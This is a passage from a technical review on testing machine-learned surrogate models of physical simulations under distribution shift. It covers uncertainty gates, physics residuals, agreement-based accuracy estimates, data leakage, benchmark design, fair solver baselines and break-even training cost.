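*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) gives an example from the chemistry of interstellar gas. On held-out cases from the source regime of one dataset, five networks of the same design typically agreed to within about 2% but were wrong by a factor of about 80.

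One remedy is to account for the limits of the model's form. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) does this with an ensemble whose spread closely matched the distribution of test errors. Another is to combine models of different kinds, which may share fewer errors. In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), the uncertainty from such an ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error on the OMat24 test set and roughly matched its size. But several current potentials are trained on OMat24, so this result is weak evidence that the method works on unfamiliar materials. If all the members learned from DFT, their agreement cannot reveal errors in DFT itself.

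### Returning unfamiliar cases to the solver

A gate can also use a distance or spread to send doubtful cases to the reference process and leave the rest to the surrogate. With their more accurate designs, Janssen and colleagues could catch over 80% of the worst 1% of errors by flagging fewer than 20% of predictions. They tested only cases from the source regime, where few predictions should need the reference process.

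Whether a gate saves time depends on what it costs and how often it calls the solver. Let a solver call cost 1, a surrogate call cost r and a gate check cost g. If the gate defers a fraction d of cases to the solver, the average cost per case is

g + d + (1 − d)r.

Setting this equal to 1 gives the break-even fraction:

d = (1 − g − r)/(1 − r).

The gate saves time only if it defers less than this. In the stellar-collapse code, r was 0.17. Thümmler and Kuroda measured g for three versions of the gate:

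| Gate | Cost of a check, g | Break-even deferral |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0.391 | 53% |
| Compiled for speed | 0.153 | 82% |
| Simplified distance that ignores correlations | 0.016 | 98% |

The gate deferred 96.8% to 99.7% of cells. At 96.8%, this part of the calculation took 1.36 times as long in the deployed version as with the solver alone, and the whole simulation ran at 0.96 times its original speed. The slowdown was small because the solver accounts for only 12% to 18% of the run time that determines overall speed. For the same reason, even a perfect surrogate that took no time to run would have sped up the code by a factor of only about 1.2.

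A better surrogate hardly reduced how often the gate deferred to the solver. Two networks differed fourfold in typical survival, but the gate still deferred 98.1% of cells with the better one, compared with 99.7% with the other. A gate based on ensemble disagreement detected unfamiliar states better and kept the simulation running longer, but it still deferred 94%. Most states really were unfamiliar, so a more accurate detector would still send most of them to the solver.

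A builder can estimate d from a short trial run before developing a gate. The builder should measure the overhead g inside the real code, where it was 0.391, because a standalone benchmark of the same check gave only 0.031.

The gate didn't ensure an accurate simulation either. In the run mentioned earlier that ended with a density error of −19.9%, the gate was sending almost every cell to the solver, yet the error began to grow after staying below 0.2% for about 600 steps. This fits the gate's low AUC for small errors.

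### Checking predictions against known physics

Anyone who knows the equations for the target regime can insert a prediction and calculate the residual, the amount by which the equations fail to hold. For the string, the residual of a predicted sag û is −kû″ − f. Unlike an input distance, the residual can detect a physics shift. Suppose a surrogate has learned the sag perfectly for tension k = 1, but the new string has k = 2. The residual for the new string then equals the load f.

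However, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. If a prediction is wrong by a·sin(nπx), the residual is k·a·n²π²·sin(nπx), so a broad error of height 0.1 (n = 1) produces as large a residual as a fine ripple of height 0.001 (n = 10). Adding 1 to the correct sag everywhere leaves the residual at zero, and the mistake shows up only when we check that the ends stay fixed. The point-load probe from earlier tests a surrogate more directly, but it needs inputs whose correct outputs are already known.

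Conservation laws and physical limits can also rule out some predictions, but a prediction that satisfies them may still be wrong. As described earlier, an interatomic potential can conserve an energy that is badly wrong. A simple limit on density would have rejected three runs in one test of the stellar-collapse code after the core's rebound. The runs finished without crashing, but their central densities were eight to nine orders of magnitude below that of nuclear matter.

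A robot's joint angles should change as its joint speeds imply. Singh measured how far predictions violated this relation, a quantity called the kinematic residual. Computing it requires no recording of the robot's future motion. Across 97 simulators, the residual had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the 100-step error. The correlation fell to 0.83 when the commands came from a controller instead of a recording.

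The kinematic residual was useful for comparing simulators but not for warning that a particular rollout had gone wrong. An alarm based on physical-consistency checks had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Forcing the predicted angles to follow the predicted speeds made the error at 368 steps 2.3 times larger, because the relation is only approximate at 50 steps per second.

A stable simulator can also be inaccurate, because it can settle into the wrong motion. Of the 17 simulators that were worse than a forecast of no change at 100 steps, 15 did not amplify small differences.

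### Estimating accuracy from agreement

For classifiers, disagreement can sometimes give an estimate of target accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts. For each pair of networks, they measured how often the two gave the same answer, once on source images and once on target images, which requires no labels. On shifts where the networks' source and target accuracies fell on a line, the pairs' source and target agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

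A builder can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. If the line has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.2 on the probit scale, a source accuracy of 95% gives an estimate of 87% on the target.

| Target images | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Average error of estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copy of CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
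| New copy of ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |

Scattered agreement is a useful sign that the builder should not trust the method's estimate. But the slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues could not explain why.

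Estimating accuracy from agreement also depends on the networks making different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they agreed too often on the target data, which made the estimated accuracy too high. Starting each copy with a different random final layer largely fixed this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative error of the estimates was 15% with random final layers and 36% to 37% otherwise.

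Estimating accuracy from how often models agree can fail when every model shares the same bias, because they can all agree on the same wrong answers. This happens when the physics changes but the inputs do not. The models agree exactly as often as before, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy. The method also does not transfer directly to surrogates that predict numbers, because two such surrogates rarely give identical answers.

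A more cautious approach estimates the worst case by training a second classifier to agree with the first on source inputs but disagree as often as possible on target inputs. The disagreement rate on target inputs minus the rate on source inputs, plus the source error and an allowance for finite samples, gives an upper bound on the target error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) improves the estimate where source and target inputs overlap, because the second classifier's two goals conflict there. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that the true error can exceed the bound if training fails to find a classifier that disagrees enough.

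### Rules for where a model works

A builder can also look for explicit conditions under which a model is accurate, called its domain of applicability. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, did this for three models that predict the formation energy of oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. A search algorithm combined simple limits on a crystal's shape, composition and bond lengths to maximise

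(share of test materials covered) × (reduction in average error).

A rule that covers 40% of the materials and lowers the error from 10 to 5 scores 2, while one that covers 5% and lowers the error from 10 to 1 scores 0.45. Counting coverage in the score therefore keeps the search from choosing a few materials that the model happened to predict well. The researchers found each rule on 500 test materials and checked it on another 100.

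| Model | Average error, all materials | Average error, inside domain | Share inside domain | Large errors, all → inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 7.6 | 44% | 12.8% → 1.7% |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 11.7 | 78% | 13.3% → 9.0% |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 10.2 | 52% | 16.2% → 10.8% |

Average errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom. A large error is one above 24.9, half the typical energy difference between the two most stable crystal structures.

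The models looked equally good on average, but MBTR was much more reliable inside its domain. To fall in that domain, a structure must have at least 50 atoms in its repeating cell, an angle of at most 98.83 degrees between the cell's two longest sides, and an average aluminium–oxygen distance of at most 2.06 ångströms.

These error figures apply to new materials from the source regime. The rule for MBTR sets no upper limit on the number of atoms, so a cell with 5,000 atoms could satisfy it even if the test set contained nothing similar. A builder should also check that new inputs lie close to the tested ones. The rule would also stay the same under a physics shift, even if errors grew for the materials that satisfy it.

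### Warning, ranking or error estimate

| Diagnostic | What it can justify | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | A warning that an input is unfamiliar | Cannot detect a physics shift |
| Ensemble spread | A ranking of predictions by likely error | Misses shared errors, and may give the wrong size |
| Physical checks | Rejection of predictions that violate a known law | A wrong prediction can pass |
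| Agreement between classifiers | An estimate of average target accuracy | Requires different mistakes and a clear line |
| Domain of applicability | An error estimate for source-regime cases that satisfy the rule | Does not establish the error in a new regime |

Ranking one surrogate's predictions also does not show which of several surrogates is best. In *SIMSHIFT*, selection methods that used no target outputs sometimes chose models far worse than the best available.

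## How should an evaluation be built so that the gap shows?

Diagnostics that use no target answers can warn a builder, but they seldom show how large the error is. To find that out, someone has to run the reference process on at least some target cases. Each run takes time and computing power, so the builder should plan the whole evaluation before training begins:

1. Write down the intended use and the shifts it involves.
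2. Split the data by whatever will be new in use, such as a whole trajectory, shape, simulator or regime.
3. Check that the target cases lie outside the training data.
4. Test one kind of shift at a time, in graded steps, and then test combinations.
5. Choose the model without using the target test answers.
6. Score the quantity and the forecast length that the user needs.
7. Train with several random seeds, and count only independent test cases.
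8. Report the target error alongside the source error, a no-skill baseline, the same architecture trained from scratch on target data, and a well-tuned conventional solver.

### Start from the intended use

The intended use determines what counts as a new case. If a company will only design more variants of one sedan with its current solver, held-out variants of that sedan are a fair test. If the company plans to move to vans and change solvers, that test doesn't show how accurate the surrogate will be after either change.

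The same reasoning applies to splitting the data. A builder who wants to predict a drone's behavior on a new flight should hold out whole flights. Cutting the recorded flights into overlapping windows and dividing them at random puts windows from the same flight in both the training and test sets. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) explains that a random split can be a valid test of interpolation.

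This kind of leakage can change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model and a multilayer perceptron on protein sequences. Under random splits, the correlation between predicted and true values averaged 0.60 for the linear model and 0.66 for the perceptron. In one such split, 1,494 test sequences closely resembled a training sequence and only 231 did not. When the split kept related sequences together, both correlations fell to about 0.51, and the perceptron's advantage disappeared.

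Leakage can also affect how long a builder trains. In *Protocol before progress* (2026), a study of predicting ships' routes, one model's validation error was lowest after 13 passes through the data when no ship appeared in both the training and validation sets. With a random split, the error kept falling until pass 28. The test sets also differed in difficulty. The error of a forecast that each ship keeps its current velocity ranged from 3.02 to 3.56 km across the splits, so the study also divides each model's error by that forecast's error.

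### Check that the target is new

Removing a whole category from the training data does not guarantee a hard test, since most of the leave-one-element-out tasks described earlier were interpolation. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) checked for novelty directly. They tested fourteen interatomic potentials on 1.45 million ordered alloy structures from AFLOW, a database of DFT calculations that none of the models had trained on. They counted a structure as familiar to a model if the model's training data included the same crystal from another source. Between 2% and 48% of the structures were familiar, depending on the model.

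For the eight models trained mainly on OMat24, the average error was 16 to 29 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom on familiar structures and 5 to 12 meV higher on novel ones. The novel structures also tended to be less stable, and all the models did worse on unstable structures. When Hart and Pursley compared structures of similar stability with the same number of elements, a gap of 4 to 11 meV remained.

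Even for the novel structures, the models had nearly always trained on similar compositions. Hart and Pursley write that with databases this large, "a truly out-of-distribution test is nearly impossible to construct". They can still measure how well a model transfers to an independent set of reference calculations. OMat24's own validation set is a weaker test of novelty, because it holds out individual arrangements of atoms rather than whole materials. Most of its crystals have distorted copies in the training set.

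### Change one thing at a time

*SURF* (Künzli, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that separates four kinds of shift in two-dimensional fluid flow. The basic dataset has flow around one cylinder, and each of the other datasets changes one aspect of it. The score is a model's error on the changed data divided by the error of the same architecture trained on the changed data, so a score of 1 means the model does as well as one trained on the changed data. The table gives averages over three training runs for two graph networks, MGN and EAGLE.

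| Change | MGN | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Finer mesh | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Wider range of speeds, sizes and fluid properties | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Two objects, wing sections and a bent channel | 3.10 | 3.68 |
| Inlet speeds that vary over time | 5.76 | 2.17 |
| All of these except the finer mesh | 3.32 | 3.73 |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on the basic dataset, with errors of 0.094 and 0.087 standard deviations. The combined test also shows little difference between them, given how much the results varied between runs. Only the separate tests show that MGN is much less accurate than the other network when inlet speeds change.

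Separate tests can also show a remedy's side effects. Training on randomly rotated copies of the basic setup lowered the combined score to 1.95 for MGN and 1.47 for EAGLE. But both networks scored slightly worse on the wider parameter range and on varying inlet speeds, by margins not much larger than the variation between runs.

Like the ratios discussed earlier, these scores should be reported with the errors themselves. *SURF* also tests each shift at only one strength. If a surrogate's error is 5% at 1.2 times the highest training speed, 6% at 1.5 times and 80% at 4 times, an engineer learns roughly how far beyond the training speeds the surrogate can be used. A single test at 4 times the highest training speed would show only that the surrogate fails there.

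The loss of accuracy on a new mesh is not small for every problem. In *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026), two surrogates trained on a fine mesh became markedly less accurate on a coarser one.

*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares physics-based, learned and hybrid weather models from national weather centres. It collects two sets of forecasts, one started from each centre's own analysis of the weather and the other from ECMWF's analysis. Because the second set shares a starting point, it shows differences between the models themselves. Comparing one model's forecasts across the two sets shows the effect of the starting point.

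### Choose the model before the final test

If a builder tries many settings and reports the one with the lowest target error, the result will look better than it is, just as the predicted performance of a design chosen by search is too high. If 20 settings all have a true target error of 30% and the measured errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest measured error will average about 24%.

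The builder can avoid this by splitting the target data into one part for fine-tuning and model selection and another for the final test. Nerrise and colleagues selected both the fine-tuned and the scratch-trained versions on the same validation simulations, then scored both on other simulations. To report zero-shot error, the builder should not use any target answers for selection.

### Score what the user needs

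A low average error can hide a failure in the quantity that matters, as with the detonation models that got the cell size wrong. For weather, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that the usual measure, RMSE, rewards forecasts that smooth out small features. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid cell. A forecast that puts the same storm in the next cell is wrong by 10 mm in both cells, so its total squared error is 200. A forecast of no rain has a total of only 100, although most users would prefer the first forecast.

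The ranking can also depend on how a simulation calls the surrogate. In the astrochemistry comparison by Janssen and colleagues, fully connected networks were the most accurate at predicting a later state directly. Networks that evolve a compressed representation of the gas were less accurate but accumulated less error in repeated predictions.

### Count independent cases

Overlapping or neighbouring test cases carry less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose a builder has 100 windows from each of ten flights, and the errors of any two windows from the same flight have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 windows then estimate the average error about as precisely as 20 independent windows would (1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20).

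McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues start their 122 forecasts three days apart for this reason. Hart and Pursley calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole chemical systems (all the alloys of the same elements) because near-copies of one alloy are not independent evidence.

### An invented example

Suppose a builder pretrains three surrogates, A, B and C, with the same architecture and source dataset but different settings. The builder then fine-tunes each one on the same 20 target simulations, and also trains another model with the same architecture from scratch on those simulations. The numbers in this example are invented.

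| Model | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% |
| B | 3% | 25% |
| C | 6% | 30% |
| Same architecture from scratch | – | 28% |
| No-skill baseline | – | 70% |

Someone choosing by source error would pick A, which is only slightly better than the no-skill baseline on the target. C does much better than A but worse than a model trained from scratch, so only B's pretraining was worth using.

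Whether B is really better than training from scratch depends on how much the errors vary between training runs. With three runs of each and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the 3-point difference is 3.7 times its standard error. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The number of target simulations matters too. If C had reached 30% without any, it would nearly match a model that needed 20 simulations, and a team that could not run them would have good reason to use C.

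Fine-tuning has outperformed training from scratch in some studies but not in others. For the car surrogates, it did worse more often than better. Li and Xiao (2026), in *SimpFlow*, pretrained a surrogate on about 9,000 shapes, using flows from a simplified theory that ignores viscosity. After fine-tuning, it outperformed a surrogate trained from scratch in all 24 combinations of task and amount of target data.

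### Compare with a fast conventional solver

Even B may not be worth using. If a conventional solver on a coarse grid is as fast as B and has a target error of 15%, the engineer should use that instead. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. Researchers should compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal run time, and they should choose a conventional method that is efficient for that problem.

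A speed comparison between a surrogate and a conventional solver is fair only at equal accuracy, because the solver can also trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and 0.5 seconds on a coarse grid, where its error is 5%. A surrogate that also has an error of 5% and takes 0.1 seconds is 1,000 times faster than the fine run, but only five times faster than the equally accurate coarse run.

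McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles that claimed a surrogate beat a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules. The researchers then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles, and the standard solver won in seven of them. In the most-cited article, the surrogate's speed advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times. In another, a surrogate reported as 12 times faster was actually 35 to 500 times slower.

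Selective reporting makes the literature look even better. In a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

The search for articles ended in April 2023 and left out weather, climate and several other fields, so the 79% may not describe current work or other kinds of surrogate. Newer reviews cite the figure rather than repeating the count, but weak baselines are still a problem. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns that they lead to exaggerated claims. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, examined three methods in detail and found weaker evidence for speed and generalisation than for in-distribution accuracy. Some newer studies include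 a suitable baseline. For example, *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* reports a low-compute, low-resolution run of the conventional solver.

### Count the cost of training

A surrogate that is faster per run may still take more computing time overall, because someone has to generate its training data and train it. According to Huang and colleagues, the 440-fold speed-up in the original Fourier Neural Operator (FNO) paper shrinks to about 1.5-fold when all of this computing time is included.

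Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, turn this into a measure. Let B be the total cost of data and training, c the cost of one surrogate run, and s the cost of one run of a conventional solver that is just accurate enough to match the surrogate. The surrogate saves computation only after

N = B/(s − c)

runs. If c is at least as large as s, it never does.

They tested eight models. On simple equations in a periodic box, the surrogates often needed hundreds of thousands of runs to break even. On flows past several obstacles, which take far more computation to simulate, most needed only a few thousand. On harder versions of the same problem, the surrogates' errors rose but N fell, because the computation needed by the matching conventional solver grew faster than that needed by the surrogate. Ranking by N also changed which model looked best. On the obstacle flows,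 several pretrained models had the lowest errors, but at the largest training budget a variant of the FNO trained from scratch broke even soonest.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting N together with the error, because a surrogate can have a low N and still not be accurate enough. They did not test any out-of-distribution cases, where N could be much higher. Suppose generating the data and training the surrogate take 10,000 seconds, and each surrogate run takes 0.1 seconds. In the source regime, a conventional solver needs 10.1 seconds to match the surrogate's error of 2%, so N is 1,000. In the target regime, the surrogate's error is 25%, which a very coarse solver run matches in 0.2 seconds, so N rises to 100,000.

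### When the benchmark is at fault

A poor score does not always mean the model is wrong. AFLOW and another DFT database, Alexandria, typically disagree by about 6 meV per atom on the same crystal, and by an average of 16 meV per atom after excluding the few differences above 1 eV. If two models' scores differ by less than this, the one with the better score may only match AFLOW's settings more closely.

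Hart and Pursley also found that the test procedure had exaggerated the advantage of the leading model, eqV2. Each potential started from AFLOW's atomic positions and adjusted them to lower the energy. eqV2 barely moved the atoms, while the other potentials moved them away from AFLOW's structure, which added to their error. After this adjustment, eqV2's error was 7 meV per atom lower than that of the runner-up, eSEN, but it was only 0.4 meV per atom lower when both were scored at AFLOW's positions.

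To look for mistakes in the reference data, the researchers searched for structures where eight models closely agreed but AFLOW's value was far from theirs. They found 15,278, of which 10,861 remained after they corrected for constant offsets between elements. Alexandria contained 3,794 of these and agreed with the models on 83% of them. On the other 643, it agreed with AFLOW, so the models were probably wrong. The 7,067 structures that Alexandria did not contain are unresolved.

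### Objections

Target tests require the heavy computation that a surrogate is usually built to avoid, but a small test can be enough to reject one. If a surrogate fails on 30% of target cases, ten random cases will include at least one failure 97% of the time. Showing that failures are rare takes many more cases, since even 100 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. The builder can add the test simulations to the training data afterwards, but will then need new ones for the next test.

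No finite set of tests covers every shift, as Künzli and colleagues acknowledge. Their benchmark contains only turbulent, two-dimensional flow well below the speed of sound. Results from one benchmark may also not hold on another. Huang and colleagues collected published results in which the FNO beat the U-Net on every task in PDEBench, but on only 43% of tasks in CFDBench and 20% in APEBench. A general benchmark therefore cannot replace tests on cases from the intended use.

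A public target set also becomes less useful once developers tune or train their models on it. Hart and Pursley could check for memorisation because some of their models had trained on Alexandria and others had not. For compounds found only in Alexandria, they estimate that any advantage from having seen them was under 1 meV per atom. But future models may train on AFLOW itself.

Weather forecasters can test a model on observations made after its training data ends, because new observations arrive every day. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 as their test year because many learned models had been trained on data through 2022 and then fine-tuned on slightly later data. Models trained on 2024 data will need a later test year. In other fields, evaluation organisers can keep the target answers secret or run new simulations for each round. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports,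 in which reviewers assess the planned experiment before anyone runs it. Researchers then cannot choose the test or the baseline after seeing which one makes their surrogate look best.
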